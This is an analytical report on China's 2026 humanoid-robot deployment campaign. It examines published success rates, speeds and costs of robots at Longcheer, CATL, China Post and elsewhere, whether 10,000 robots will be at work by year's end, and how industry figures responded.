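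## How well do humanoid robots do factory, warehouse and hospital work?

Robots with human-like upper bodies have become reliable at a few narrow factory jobs, such as loading tablets into test equipment. At some parcel centres they now work nearly as fast as people. In hospitals, robots mostly carry supplies, and those robots are hardly humanoid. Almost all the performance figures come from companies that make, use or invest in the robots.

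### What to measure

Site owners need to know a robot's success rate, its speed compared with a person's, how many hours it works before someone has to step in, and what each task costs. Companies mostly publish the first two.

A success rate is the share of attempts that the robot completes correctly, so it depends on what counts as an attempt. Dropping a part, picking it up and finishing the job may count as a success in one trial and a failure in another. Speed should be averaged over a whole shift, because the fastest cycle leaves out pauses, jams and battery changes.

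As in the official battery example, the time between interventions largely determines whether the robot saves any labour. Suppose a robot costs 15 yuan an hour to own and run and completes 180 tasks an hour, and the technician who looks after it costs 60 yuan an hour. Each task costs about 0.12 yuan if the technician can manage ten robots, but 0.25 yuan if two equally fast and accurate robots take up all of the technician's time.

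### Tablets and seat-belt parts

AgiBot has published the most detailed figures, from its trials at Longcheer, a contract manufacturer of tablets and phones. In April 2026 it livestreamed one G2 robot for just over eight hours at Longcheer's plant in Nanchang. The G2 has two arms and a flexible waist on a wheeled base. It picked tablets off a moving conveyor, put them into test fixtures and sorted the good ones from the bad. *Rare marathon livestream proves China’s smart factory robot ready to work, dependably*, a Xinhua report by Yi, gives a success rate above 99.5 per cent and 18 to 20 seconds per operation. The robot handled 310 tablets an hour, the same number as two human workstations.

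At 18 to 20 seconds per operation, a robot completes 180 to 200 operations an hour, so it could reach 310 tablets an hour only by often moving two at once, which it may well have done with its two arms. In a press release, AgiBot (2026) describes 310 an hour as the maximum and reports an output of about 3,000 tablets per shift, which would take nearly ten hours at that speed.

Even with a success rate of 99.5 per cent, the robot would fail about 12 times in eight hours at that speed. AgiBot also reported downtime losses below 4 per cent, or at most 19 minutes in an eight-hour shift. It called human intervention "minimal" but gave no number.

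From 23 to 28 June, eight G2 robots worked in a section of the same plant where tablets go through several quality tests. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) describes them as running 24 hours a day. Six full days would be 144 hours, but AgiBot reported only "more than 64 hours" of operation when the run ended. Robotics 24/7's *AGIBOT rolls off 15,000th robot from production line* gives about 100 cumulative hours, also from AgiBot. The lower figure is about 11 hours a day, so the robots probably didn't run round the clock.

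AgiBot reported that the robots completed 64,828 tasks with a success rate of 99.99 per cent. That is about six failures, or one in 10,000 tasks, compared with up to one in 200 in April. If AgiBot counted failures the same way both times, the robots had become far more reliable.

Their pace was less impressive. If all eight worked for 64 hours, each completed about 127 tasks an hour, or one every 28 seconds. They may have spent some of that time waiting for tests to finish, since a robot on a shared line can't work faster than the equipment around it.

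Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026) notes that the public materials don't fully explain whether the robots kept pace with the line, how long they took to recover from faults, or how many engineers supported them. The number of engineers matters most, because if several stood by throughout, the run is good evidence of reliability but not of savings. 经济参考报 reported in June that AgiBot planned to deploy 100 G2 robots by the third quarter of 2026, but Gasgoo's November article still mentions only eight at Longcheer.

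A G2 has also worked on seat-belt parts at a plant owned by the car supplier Joyson. According to Gasgoo, the robot took 15.28 seconds per cycle on average and 12.97 at its fastest, while the line had previously averaged 18 seconds. People's Daily's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) apparently describes the same trial and reports an efficiency gain of about a third, but that figure is based on the fastest cycle. At its average speed, the robot could process about 18 per cent more parts an hour. Its success rate was about 99 per cent, so it would have failed about 19 times in eight hours, which is as often as the official battery example allows.

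The 2026 trials were at least longer and clearer than AgiBot's earlier ones. In July 2025, a team of its A2-W robots completed "two full logistics shifts" during a three-hour livestream, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025). The robots moved more than 800 boxes per shift, but a shift can't have lasted much more than an hour and a half.

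### Battery packs, cars and clothes

CATL itself announced in December 2025 that a humanoid robot called Moz, or Xiao Mo, had a success rate of more than 99 per cent in its battery testing. CleanTechnica's *Humanoid Robot Battery Production* (2025) quotes CATL as saying that the robot also worked as efficiently as skilled workers.

CATL also expected the robots to triple the daily workload, according to Yicai's *China's CATL Deploys Embodied Intelligent Robots at Luoyang Battery Plant*. *World's largest EV battery maker CATL rolls out humanoid robots* (Phan, 2025) describes their speed as comparable to a worker's but their endurance as much greater, so the tripling probably comes from working 24 hours a day instead of one eight-hour shift. A factory that already staffs three shifts would need fewer workers but would not test more packs.

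CATL's founder backs Spirit AI, the start-up that developed Moz, so the company has an interest in the robot's success. CATL presented the project as a deployment at scale, but Caixin's *CATL Tests Humanoid Robots on Battery Production Lines* (2025) reported that it had begun testing the robots. According to a machine-written summary on the same page, CATL had not disclosed the robots' cost.

A second robot at CATL, Galbot's wheeled S1, does heavier work. It picks and carries materials used to make battery modules and packs, and its two arms can lift 50 kilograms together, according to 凤凰网科技's *首款搭载宁德时代电池的人形机器人上岗* (2026). Nearly 100 of these robots were in use by June, according to *宁德时代，选了这家机器人* (2026) from the investment site 投资界, which reports that they had moved 30-kilogram boxes around the clock for more than three months since passing CATL's acceptance test in March.

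*宁王严选，银河通用* (2026), an article on another investment site, 投中网, calls Galbot the only embodied-AI company to have passed CATL's acceptance test. If that is true, Moz had still not passed six months after CATL called it an "indispensable member" of the production line. But the article is close to an advertisement for Galbot, in which CATL had invested 1.1 billion yuan. Neither site gives a success rate or compares the S1's speed with a worker's. A hundred robots in continuous use would be stronger evidence than any livestream, but only if CATL published how often they stopped.

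There is even less evidence on UBTech's Walker robots. The company told 经济参考报 that the robots had gone to several leading manufacturers for training and work, and that it was checking their stability, coordination and efficiency, but it gave no results. By August 2026 nearly ten carmakers, including Xiaomi, BYD, SAIC and FAW, were testing embodied AI on real production lines, according to a Xinhua article in 中国信息报 (2026). The jobs included moving materials and loading machines. The article doesn't report how many of the robots were humanoid.

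Clothing factory work is harder for robots because fabric stretches and slips. Aitu, a company in Zhejiang, told Xinhua that in work on one type of garment and one fabric, its robots successfully separated pieces of fabric 97 per cent of the time. More than 98 per cent of the resulting sewing met quality standards. If the two steps are independent, about 95 out of 100 pieces pass both.

Aitu estimates that a robot would pay for itself in about 18 months, one of the few financial figures these companies have given. A 180,000-yuan robot would have to save 10,000 yuan a month to do that. The estimate is a forecast for trials at Chinese garment makers, and payback would take longer if the factory often changed fabrics and had to retrain the robot.

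### Parcels at China Post and SF Express

Robotera's robots feed small parcels onto sorting lines. Cheng reported that by June 2026 they were in more than ten logistics centres run by China Post and SF Express. The often-cited claim that they reach up to 85 per cent of human efficiency appears in the machine-written summary of Caixin's June article. Robotera's founder, Chen Jianyu, gave Cheng a less exact comparison, saying the robots could process up to 1,200 parcels an hour, which approached human productivity in some logistics settings.

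China Daily's *Humanoid robots introduced to Guangzhou parcel-sorting lines for 24/7 operations* (2026) describes eight robots on test at China Post's Jianggao centre. They fed 800 parcels an hour, and the goal was 1,600 by the second quarter of 2027, which would nearly match human workers. Eleven days later, Xinhua's *China's AI Robots Sort Up to 1,200 Parcels an Hour* (2026) gave that higher figure for the Guangzhou centre. The two figures may be compatible, since the first is current output and the second is a maximum.

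By November, robots were handling more parcels an hour. CRI's *Roboter-Power für den „Double 11“-Ansturm in Chengdu* (2026) reports that two humanoids on trial at SF Express in Chengdu handled 1,200 parcels an hour, but does not name their maker. They took parcels from sorting bins, turned the labels upwards and placed them on a conveyor. At China Post's Hangzhou centre, 45 Robotera M7 robots had improved from 1,200 items an hour in early September to more than 1,500, according to Gasgoo's *45 Robotera M7 Embodied Robots Start Work at China Post in Hangzhou* (2026).

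None of these reports makes clear whether the rate is for one robot or the whole group. The table shows what each reading would mean.

| Site and source | Robots | Items an hour | Seconds per item if one robot does it all | Seconds per item for each robot if the group shares it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou, China Daily | 8 | 800 | 4.5 | 36 |
| Chengdu, CRI | 2 | 1,200 | 3 | 6 |
| Hangzhou, Gasgoo | 45 | more than 1,500 | 2.4 | 108 |

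If the Hangzhou rate is for the whole group of robots, each robot moved less than one parcel every 90 seconds. Nobody would expand a project that slow, so the rate is almost certainly for one robot or one small workstation. The same is probably true in Guangzhou.

If a person handles slightly more than 1,600 parcels an hour, a robot handling 800 works at about half human speed, one handling 1,200 at about three-quarters, and one handling 1,500 at more than nine-tenths. At 85 per cent of human speed, a robot would handle about 1,360 an hour, which is more than the maximum Chen gave in June but less than the Hangzhou rate in November. The 85 per cent figure was therefore probably a little too high when it appeared, unless it referred to a site where people worked more slowly.

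Robots can make up for low speed by working longer hours. At 800 parcels an hour, a robot would need 16 hours to match what a person does in eight. Eight robots working around the clock at that rate would handle about 154,000 parcels a day, or 2.4 per cent of the 6.5 million items that the Guangzhou centre processes daily.

The savings depend heavily on speed, because sorting a parcel by hand is already cheap. If a robot costs 300,000 yuan, the lower end of the average price range that MERICS gives, and works 20 hours a day, 300 days a year, for three years, its purchase price alone adds 0.021 yuan to the cost of each parcel at 800 parcels an hour. A worker who costs 30 yuan an hour and handles 1,600 parcels an hour costs 0.019 yuan per parcel. At 1,500 parcels an hour, the robot's purchase price falls to 0.011 yuan per parcel, which leaves some money for maintenance and supervision. The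 improvement in Hangzhou could therefore turn a loss into a saving.

### Guiding, delivery and patient care in hospitals

The June notice includes hospital work, but results from factories are weak evidence of how well robots would do in hospitals. Guiding visitors, delivering supplies and caring for patients require very different machines.

A hospital guide robot answers questions and leads people to the right department. It needs to understand speech and find its way through a crowd, but it doesn't need hands. A screen on a wheeled base can do this, so a humanoid body mainly attracts attention. The share of visitors who reach the right room without asking anyone else is a better measure of the robot's usefulness than the number of conversations it has.

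Delivery robots are the most established of the three, and few of them look human. Aethon's TUG, which American hospitals have used for years, is a self-driving cart that carries medicines, meals and linen. It has no arms, so staff load and unload it. Moxi, from the American company Diligent Robotics, has a head and one arm on a wheeled base. Moxi would be a borderline case under the campaign's planning form.

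Patient care requires physical contact with people who may be frail, confused or in pain. Researchers at Japan's Waseda University have built AIREC, a humanoid prototype that can roll a person onto their side, but in 2025 they didn't expect it to be ready for care facilities until about 2030. Success rates that are acceptable in factories would be dangerous in patient care. On a ward where 20 patients need turning every two hours, a robot that did all the turning and succeeded 99 per cent of the time would fail more than twice a day.

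Chinese robot makers have said little about which of these jobs their humanoids do. 投资界 lists healthcare among the settings where Galbot's robots have gained experience, but doesn't describe the work. Cheng reported more detail about Galbot's unstaffed shops in Beijing, where its robots took 46 seconds to pick up and hand over a cup of coffee in August 2025 and, less than a year later, 18 seconds. Robots might get faster at fetching things from a hospital storeroom in a similar way, but turning a patient is a very different task from serving coffee.

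### Deployments outside China

The longest well-documented factory trial of a two-legged humanoid took place in the United States. Figure, a Californian company, reported in November 2025 that its Figure 02 robots had worked at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, for about 11 months. They loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in 1,250 hours of operation, or one part every 50 seconds on average. By comparison, AgiBot's six-day run amounts to about 512 robot-hours if all eight robots worked throughout. Both companies reported their own results.

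Agility Robotics said in the same month that its two-legged robot Digit had moved more than 100,000 plastic boxes at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. A parcel robot working at 1,200 items an hour would handle 100,000 in about 83 hours. The two jobs aren't directly comparable, because Digit has to walk with each box while the parcel robot stays beside its conveyor, but the difference is large enough to show how much time walking can take.

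Other foreign projects have been slower or shorter. Caixin's machine-written summary from December 2025 says that trials in car plants, including those at BMW and Mercedes-Benz, typically lasted less than a month, though Figure's account of its work at BMW contradicts this. The summary also cites American media reports that problems with the robots' hands had delayed Tesla's plan to put thousands of humanoids in its factories. Chinese companies appear to be testing robots in more workplaces than foreign companies are, but there is no sign that they have solved a problem that others have not.

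### Longer jobs and unfamiliar objects

Because errors add up over a long job, a robot that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time would complete only about 74 per cent of ten-step garments without an error. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, told Xinhua that humanoids could do individual processes well but could not run a whole production flow without people. Lou expected companies to test single processes until 2028 and to coordinate several tasks on a larger scale between 2028 and 2030.

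Research from 2026 is more encouraging about long tasks than about unfamiliar ones. Wang and colleagues' robots did well at jobs such as making tea, but they had practised those same jobs. According to Xinhua, a robot that has learned to handle one material may still struggle with a new one. Dust and reflections can also interfere with its cameras.

Developers like to show that their robots can cope with interference. When someone removed a product from the box a Robotera robot was packing, the robot noticed and put it back. At the World Robot Conference in August 2026, visitors took away the bread and covered the bottle while a Galbot robot was making breakfast, and the robot adjusted. These abilities are useful, but the companies chose the task and the location, and a few successful recoveries don't show how often the robots succeed.

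The World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing the same month, were a somewhat tougher test. They included 21 events based on real work, such as weighing powder, serving a meal and clearing obstacles in an emergency. The organisers banned remote control in many events and gave autonomous tasks twice the weight of remotely controlled ones. They said small disturbances in the physical environment were still a core difficulty for robots working on their own.

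AgiBot needed about four months to get its first factory workstation running, but one to two weeks for each later copy. According to Yi, retraining the G2 for a new tablet model takes less than four hours. These times suggest that skills transfer well between similar products at similar stations, but they don't show how long a robot would take to learn work in a clothing factory or a hospital.

### Is the human form needed?

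Logistics companies have automated for decades without humanoid robots. Łysoń (2026), in *45 humanoidalnych robotów dostało pracę na poczcie*, asks why sorting centres should now need robots with heads, torsos and hands. A fixed arm is usually cheaper for a job that rarely changes, and even AgiBot accepts that traditional automation works very well for fixed, fast and highly standardised processes. Longcheer's robotics manager, Li Long, sees robot arms and embodied AI as complementary.

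Supporters of humanoids reply that many jobs do change. When a factory introduces a new phone or tablet, a conventional robot may need new tooling, reprogramming and days of downtime. Yi says the G2 can reuse 95 per cent of its equipment.

However, less downtime makes up for a slow robot only when the factory changes models often. Suppose a conventional machine handles a tablet every 10 seconds and needs three days to change models, while a G2 takes 19 seconds and needs four hours. If both run around the clock, the conventional machine produces more when each model stays in production for longer than about six days. The case for the G2 therefore depends mainly on the cost of custom tooling and on whether the factory can move the robot to other work when demand falls.

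The other argument for the humanoid form is that these sites are designed for people, with benches, shelves and handles at human height. This is a good reason to give a robot two arms and a reach similar to a person's, but a weak reason to give it legs, because most factories have flat floors, and beds and wheelchairs have to be able to get around hospitals.

Robot makers seem to agree that this work often doesn't require legs, judging by the robots they deliver. The G2 and S1 have wheels. Robotera's M7 is an upper body that can be mounted on wheels or legs, and customers can choose its hands. Gasgoo reports that simple grippers are better for sorting regular items at high speed, while five-fingered hands suit fragile or jumbled ones. Wiring on a motor production line in Anhui doesn't require legs either; human-like hands do it within 10 seconds, 中国信息报 reports.

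There is still a commercial case for a general-purpose body. AgiBot is using the same model, the G2, for seat-belt parts and tablets, and plans to put dozens on phone-testing lines at Lens Technology. If one model can do many jobs, its maker can produce it in large numbers and spread the development cost. A human-like shape may also make it easier for a robot to learn from recordings of people.

In factories, the evidence supports using two-armed wheeled robots to load and test products that change often. A factory that makes the same part for years would probably do better with a fixed arm. Parcel centres have a reasonable case for using robots that can sustain 1,500 items an hour, but a robot that feeds a conveyor needs only a stationary upper body. A specialised machine may be better for emptying lorries. The company 赛那德 says its unloading robot moves up to 1,000 items an hour, including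 irregular parcels.

Hospitals can already use wheeled robots for deliveries, so they have little reason to pay extra for humanoids, and patient care is still a research problem. Legs would be most useful on stairs, ladders and rubble. The campaign's hazardous jobs may take robots into such places, but its standardised factory trials provide almost no evidence of how well they would work there.

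## Will 10,000 robots be at work by the end of 2026?

China probably won't have 10,000 humanoid robots at work by the end of 2026, if "at work" means doing regular and useful work in factories, warehouses and similar places. There are enough robots, since Chinese companies made more than 40,000 in the first half of the year. But in October MIIT counted only a little over 300 scenarios, which would use about 3,000 robots if each were as large as the official example. As of 5 December, MIIT and SASAC do not appear to have published a count of robots at work. They could still declare success, because the target in the Chinese text is the capacity to deploy robots on this scale, which is much easier to claim than 10,000 working robots.

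### From "capacity" to "commercial use"

The figure comes from the phrase 带动形成万台级规模落地能力, which ends a sentence on the campaign's goals in the text that 工信微报 published. A fairly literal translation is "bring about a capacity for deployment on the scale of ten thousand units". The final word, 能力, means capacity or ability. The suffix 级 makes the number an order of magnitude rather than an exact quantity. The phrase doesn't specify humanoids, because 台 is the ordinary counting word for machines of any kind.

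Some English reports kept this meaning. China Policy wrote of "ten-thousand-unit-scale deployment capacity", and Gasgoo used similar words. But Caixin's *Tech Brief (June 10)* (2026) described a goal of putting more than 10,000 humanoid robots into commercial use. This changed the target in two ways, from capacity to use and from machines in general to humanoids. China Economic Review's *China targets 10,000 commercially deployed humanoid robots by end-2026* (2026) repeated the claim on the same day and credited Caixin, so it is not independent confirmation.

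科技日报 (Science and Technology Daily) published both versions. On 9 June it reported the capacity wording in Chinese. Later that month, in an article for its English edition, *Training Initiative for Humanoid Robots, Embodied Intelligence*, Tang (2026) wrote that China would push for the "commercial rollout of 10,000 humanoid robots". Tang was summarising the same notice and did not indicate that the agencies had changed it.

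Some Chinese experts also expect actual robots, so translation is not the whole explanation. Wei Kai, who heads the AI institute at CAICT, told 经济参考报 that the campaign's "ten-thousand-unit-scale deployment task" (万台级落地任务) would quickly bring in orders for robots and their parts. MIIT's science and technology department left the figure out of its explanation in 中国电子报, so that explanation doesn't settle the matter.

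The literal reading is the better guide to what the agencies committed to. The notice gives exact minimums for scenarios and exact dates for reports, so the agencies probably chose the word "capacity" deliberately.

### What would count as success?

If capacity here means the ability to make 10,000 robots, the industry had it before the campaign began. Officials have used the number as a production milestone before, as when Beijing's science and technology commission (北京市科委) proposed in its draft plan for 2025 to 2027 that the city's total output pass 10,000 units by 2027. But the industry as a whole had already reached that number in 2025, which would make it pointless as a national production goal for 2026, so MIIT and SASAC presumably meant something more.

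The agencies may have meant the ability to install and support robots in such numbers, which is much harder. AgiBot takes one to two weeks to set up each copy of a workstation after the first. At that rate, installing 10,000 robots in the 22 weeks between the June plans and the November reports would take about 450 to 900 teams, assuming each robot had its own workstation and each team set up one at a time. The agencies haven't said how to measure this capacity, so they could cite high output, a hundred successful scenarios and a few service companies as evidence that the industry was ready for 10,000 robots, regardless of where the robots actually were.

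Caixin's version sounds stricter, but "commercial use" is also a loose term. It covers humanoids that dance at a shopping centre for a daily fee or greet hotel guests. One rental platform in the Yangtze River Delta had several hundred insured humanoids. If rentals, reception work and paid performances all count, China may already have passed 10,000, and little of that total would be due to the campaign.

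The strictest test is productive work. 经济日报's *人形机器人加速开启作业模式* (2026) lists what matters once a robot moves from the stage to a job: the quality of its work, how well it adapts to its surroundings, whether it keeps running, how efficiently it works with people, and whether the benefits justify the cost. An Yun, a researcher at the consultancy 赛智产业研究院, told the newspaper that a robot needs a specific post, a work process and an acceptance standard. Its owner also needs arrangements for maintenance and for taking over in an emergency. Ge Jin, president of the robot company 普罗宇宙, put precision, return on investment and keeping pace with the production line ahead of versatility.

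By this standard, a robot would count only if it had a defined job, had passed the site owner's acceptance test and worked regular shifts. This is close to another goal in the notice, validation and routine deployment in "a batch of representative scenarios". The agencies set no number for that goal and attached the 10,000 figure to the one that is hardest to check.

Some of the robots companies announce would be hard to classify as productive or not. In June, 经济日报 reported that several models had started work at a JD MALL store, run by the online retailer JD.com, where they greeted visitors, showed them around, gave shopping advice, restocked shelves and kept watch over the shop. Restocking shelves is productive if the robot does it properly. Greeting visitors might be too, but a shop would have to show that it sold more or needed fewer staff, not just that people stopped to take photographs.

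### Which machines and sites count?

The planning form is the best indication of what the agencies will count. Under "November 2026 deployment targets", each province or company enters the number of complete machines it plans to deploy in a scenario. This total covers legged and wheeled humanoids, four-legged robots and similar machines.

Ten thousand such machines could include many robot dogs. Four-legged robots suit patrols of substations, tunnels and chemical plants, and central state-owned enterprises have many such sites. This work doesn't require hands or the hardest parts of the technology. A power company could meet much of its commitment with robot dogs and have hardly any humanoids. That would be reasonable for the company, but it would provide little evidence about humanoids in industry.

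Near-identical scenarios count once, but the form has no similar rule for robots. Five car plants that each used ten robots to sort the same kind of parts would count as one scenario but could presumably report 50 robots. A province therefore has to find different tasks to fill its scenario quota, but can raise its robot count more easily by repeating one successful task at many sites.

Provinces may also include their companies' sites elsewhere, so some robots could be counted twice. A Shanghai company's factory in Jiangsu could appear in both Shanghai's and Jiangsu's plans. If the factory belonged to a central state-owned enterprise, the parent company could list it too, and adding up the plans would count ten robots as thirty. MIIT could find most duplicates because each row of the form gives the site's owner and a specific task, but it hasn't explained in the form or the notice how it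 will treat them.

The number of robots on the form is also a plan, so a consortium that entered ten in June might have two by November, or ten that are still in training. The notice requires the final reports to include figures on how well each scenario worked, but it doesn't specifically require the number of robots in routine use.

### How many scenarios would 10,000 robots need?

The only official indication of how large a scenario might be is the form's sample entry, which has ten robots. If every scenario were that size, the minimum of 20 scenarios in each of the ten provinces and municipalities would give 200 scenarios and 2,000 robots. Reaching 10,000 robots would take another 800 scenarios from central state-owned enterprises, or 80 companies with the minimum of ten scenarios each.

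That is about four-fifths of all non-financial central state-owned enterprises. The table shows how the result changes with the number of scenarios.

| Scenarios | Basis | Robots, at ten per scenario | Robots per scenario needed for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | National goal for high-value scenarios | 1,000 | 100 |
| 200 | Minimum for the ten provinces and municipalities | 2,000 | 50 |
| 300 | MIIT's approximate count in October | 3,000 | about 33 |
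| 1,000 | The ten, plus 80 companies at the minimum | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1,200 | The ten, plus about 100 companies at the minimum | 12,000 | about 8 |

Reaching 10,000 robots across 300 scenarios would take an average of about 33 per scenario. A few sites have more. CATL had nearly 100 Galbot robots in its battery plants by June, and China Post had 45 Robotera machines in Hangzhou by November. But China Post's Guangzhou test and Longcheer's tablet factory had eight each, and SF Express was trying two in Chengdu. These five examples add up to about 160 robots, less than 2 per cent of 10,000. The list is incomplete, and some of the examples may lie outside the campaign, but robot makers readily announce large deployments.

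The total could still grow quickly if a few scenarios were copied across whole industries. A hundred parcel centres with 45 robots each would use 4,500. The agencies designed the campaign to encourage this kind of copying, and it is the most plausible way to reach 10,000. But it would take longer than five months, because a sensible logistics company would want to see the first centre get through a busy season before ordering robots for the rest.

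### Robots shipped in 2025 and made in 2026

Published totals for 2025 already exceed 10,000, but they differ. Xinhua reported that China shipped 14,400 humanoid robots, about eight in ten worldwide. 经济参考报 gave about 17,000 and attributed the figure only to unnamed "data". MERICS put production at 12,800, about 90 per cent of the world total.

Shipments more likely exceed production because the sources define humanoids differently than because companies sold robots from stock, since the industry is so young. The shares support this, as Xinhua's figures imply about 18,000 humanoids worldwide and about 3,600 from outside China, while those in MERICS imply about 14,200 and 1,400. The sources must have counted different machines, and could easily disagree about wheeled robots or small models for schools and hobbyists. The figure of 17,000 may even be a world total that the newspaper applied to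 China by mistake, since it is close to the 18,000 that Xinhua's share implies. Neither article explains its method, so the gap of roughly 2,600 robots remains unresolved.

The uncertainty matters less in 2026 because output has grown so much. In July, Gan Xiaobin, deputy director of MIIT's science and technology department, forecast that China would make more than 100,000 humanoids during the year, according to China Daily's *China's output of humanoid robot to exceed 100,000 this year* (2026). The department's director, Wei Wei, repeated the forecast at a press conference on 19 October. He said that output had passed 40,000 in the first half of the year and that companies had developed more than 400 models (李, *今年我国人形机器人整机产品产量预计将突破10万台*, 2026).

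To reach 100,000, makers would need to produce about 10,000 robots a month in the second half, up from an average of about 6,700 in the first. That increase is steep but possible. At the first-half pace, the industry was making 10,000 robots every six or seven weeks.

Company figures are consistent with rapid growth, although AgiBot's total may include robots that are not humanoid. Unitree had made about 11,000 two-legged humanoids by early June, according to Internet Info Agency's *Humanoid Robot Mass Production Accelerates as Companies Advance Embodied AI and Driver* (2026). AgiBot finished its 15,000th robot later that month, less than three months after its 10,000th. Shanghai Municipal Government calls all 15,000 humanoid robots, but Internet Info Agency calls them "embodied intelligent" robots, a wider category that could include four-legged machines.

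Together the two companies had made about 26,000 robots since they started. Even if they had built all of them in 2026, which they hadn't, other makers would have needed to produce about 14,000 in six months to bring the national total to 40,000. That is nearly as many as China shipped in all of 2025, by Xinhua's count. Smaller companies may have grown that fast, especially those that sell cheap consumer models. MIIT may also use a broad definition of a humanoid robot.

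### Why output says little about work

Ten thousand working robots would be a tenth of the 100,000 that MIIT expects, but the target could still be missed because not every robot goes to a production line. Universities buy humanoids for research, event companies rent them out, training grounds use them to record data, and robot makers keep some for their own tests. MIIT gave no breakdown of buyers with its output figures.

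A robot at a factory may also be idle or still in training, and the same robot can go through several trials in one year, so adding up the robots in each announcement would count it several times. Output and shipment figures help in judging whether makers can supply the campaign, but a count of working robots has to come from the sites where they are used.

UBTech has formed a joint venture with C&D, a supply-chain and property company in Fujian, to sell at least 10,000 humanoids by 2030, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot upstart sets goal of selling at least 10,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The partners want to use the robots in warehouses, security patrols and public spaces, and are looking at supply-chain finance to make them more affordable. This is only one venture, and Fujian is not among the ten places in the notice. Still, UBTech has years of experience in car plants, and it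 has allowed about four years to sell as many robots as readers of the English reports expected to see in use within seven months.

### What has happened since June?

Wei's press conference in October was the latest official account of progress. China.org.cn's *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (Zhang, 2026) reports that companies were testing and deploying robots in more than 300 priority scenarios. 李's Chinese report is more cautious: it says the ministry was encouraging faster validation and deployment in those scenarios, so it is unclear how many of them had robots in regular use. In both accounts, Wei gave no number of robots for these scenarios and did not mention the 10,000 figure.

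The count of 300 also gives some idea of how many central state-owned enterprises took part. Wei used the same Chinese term, 重点场景, that the agencies use for the quotas, so the 300 may well be the whole list. If so, and if the provinces and municipalities supplied their minimum of 200, the companies supplied roughly a hundred, which is what ten companies would supply at the minimum of ten each. Or MIIT may have removed weak and overlapping entries, or counted only scenarios where work had begun. Any of these explanations would make the 80 companies in the earlier calculation look unlikely.

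If about one in three of the 300 scenarios succeeds, the campaign will meet its goal of more than 100 high-value ones. Wei's examples were warehousing and logistics, catering and retail, and household services. Household services are not among the nine settings in the notice, so MIIT may have widened the campaign or included projects that started elsewhere. Wei probably didn't mention factories because the press conference was about technology in commerce.

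Tianjin has published the most detailed provincial targets among those discussed here. 天津市政府's *天津市智能机器人产业创新发展行动方案（2026—2028年）* divides the city's 100 demonstration scenarios into at least 40 in manufacturing, 30 in special work and 30 in public services. The special work includes offshore operations, ports and electricity maintenance, where Tianjin already has strengths. The city's industry bureau and state-asset regulator share responsibility for the real-workplace training spaces. This arrangement copies the national partnership between MIIT and SASAC and gives Tianjin a way to involve city-owned companies.

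Tianjin has no target for the number of robots at work, and its plan covers underwater robots, drones and ordinary industrial machines as well as humanoids. If all ten provinces and municipalities reached 100 scenarios with ten robots each, they would have 10,000 robots even without the central state-owned enterprises. But on Tianjin's timetable, that would happen at the end of 2028, and many of the robots would not be humanoids.

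Shanghai instead asked applicants for individual projects. Its application template requires milestones and measurable results, so the city should be able to track each project's progress. But the template doesn't show which sites Shanghai selected or how many robots they use.

Less evidence is available for central state-owned enterprises. Norinco's robot consortium published ten scenarios in August, only as many as the campaign required from a single participating company. Wei Kai's prediction of rapid orders is hard to check because neither MIIT nor SASAC appears to have published a total for the companies' purchases or leases. Even an order total could overstate deliveries, since a framework agreement for 1,000 robots may lead to far fewer being delivered.

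The final reports were due on 30 November, and no national summary appears to have become public in the five days since. The agencies first have to collect and evaluate reports from at least ten local governments and an unknown number of companies, so the lack of a summary is not a sign of failure. If they publish the results, the number of robots in routine use would be more informative than the number "deployed", particularly if the agencies separate humanoids from four-legged robots and report how many hours the robots work.

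MIIT may eventually be able to make such a count without relying on the participants. Its identity platform reportedly logs joint wear and battery status, which would show whether a robot moves every day or stands in a storeroom. Wei also said in October that the ministry would build a monitoring system for the humanoid industry, though 李 does not report whether it would track the robots' use as well as their production.

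## How did the Chinese industry and foreign observers respond?

Chinese robot makers and researchers welcomed the notice, and most of those who commented stood to gain from it. A few foreign research firms analysed it, while foreign governments and rival manufacturers responded to Chinese robots in general. Investors were enthusiastic about humanoids well before June. Unitree's shares opened in August at seven times their offer price, then lost more than 60 per cent by mid-October before recovering part of the loss.

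### Robot makers, researchers and customers

Shao Hao, a senior director of the robotics lab at the smartphone maker Vivo, told Tian that the agencies wanted companies to move from demonstrating single robots to building whole systems that do real work. He conceded that six months was not long, but thought a concentrated effort could help companies settle on workable technology sooner. Shao was not a neutral observer, since Vivo has its own robotics lab to justify. His view is plausible, but a short deadline also favours whatever works soonest, so companies may settle on wheeled robots with simple grippers and neglect more general designs that need several years.

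An engineer at EngineAI, a humanoid maker in Shenzhen, told People's Daily's overseas edition that there was a "wall" between robot developers, who didn't understand workplaces, and users, who didn't understand the technology. The engineer expected the application consortia to remove it. EngineAI has an interest in the consortia because it needs access to factories, but the complaint is credible. On the battery line, for example, factory staff know which connectors stick, while the robot maker knows what its gripper can detect.

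Zhu Minghao, who runs a research centre on high-end manufacturing at Beijing Jiaotong University, told 经济参考报 that the robot makers' customers should open their sites faster and find new ways to share the benefits and risks with their suppliers. This is probably the most useful of the Chinese comments, because the site's owner bears much of the cost when a robot stops the line, while the robot maker keeps a skill it can sell to others. MIIT and SASAC encourage such agreements but do not require them.

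Wei Kai of CAICT was the most optimistic. Wei expected quick orders and, over the medium term, expected data from working sites to improve Chinese AI models and the consortia to produce leading companies and specialised suppliers. In the long run, Wei thought customers would no longer find robots hard to use or be afraid of them. CAICT works under MIIT, whose policy Wei was commenting on. CAICT's later study of training grounds found that developers could use only a small part of the data recorded there, which is a reason for caution about the benefits Wei expected from data.

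Several companies used the attention to promote their own plans. Robotera's co-founder Xi Yue told Cheng that the company was already delivering on orders for thousands of robots this year. The 45 Robotera machines at China Post's Hangzhou centre would be a small part of those orders. Galbot's co-founder Zhang Zhizheng planned to open unstaffed shops in ten cities and said the company's S1 robot was also working for the carmaker BAIC. Both companies had these projects under way before the notice, so the projects don't show that the campaign created new demand.

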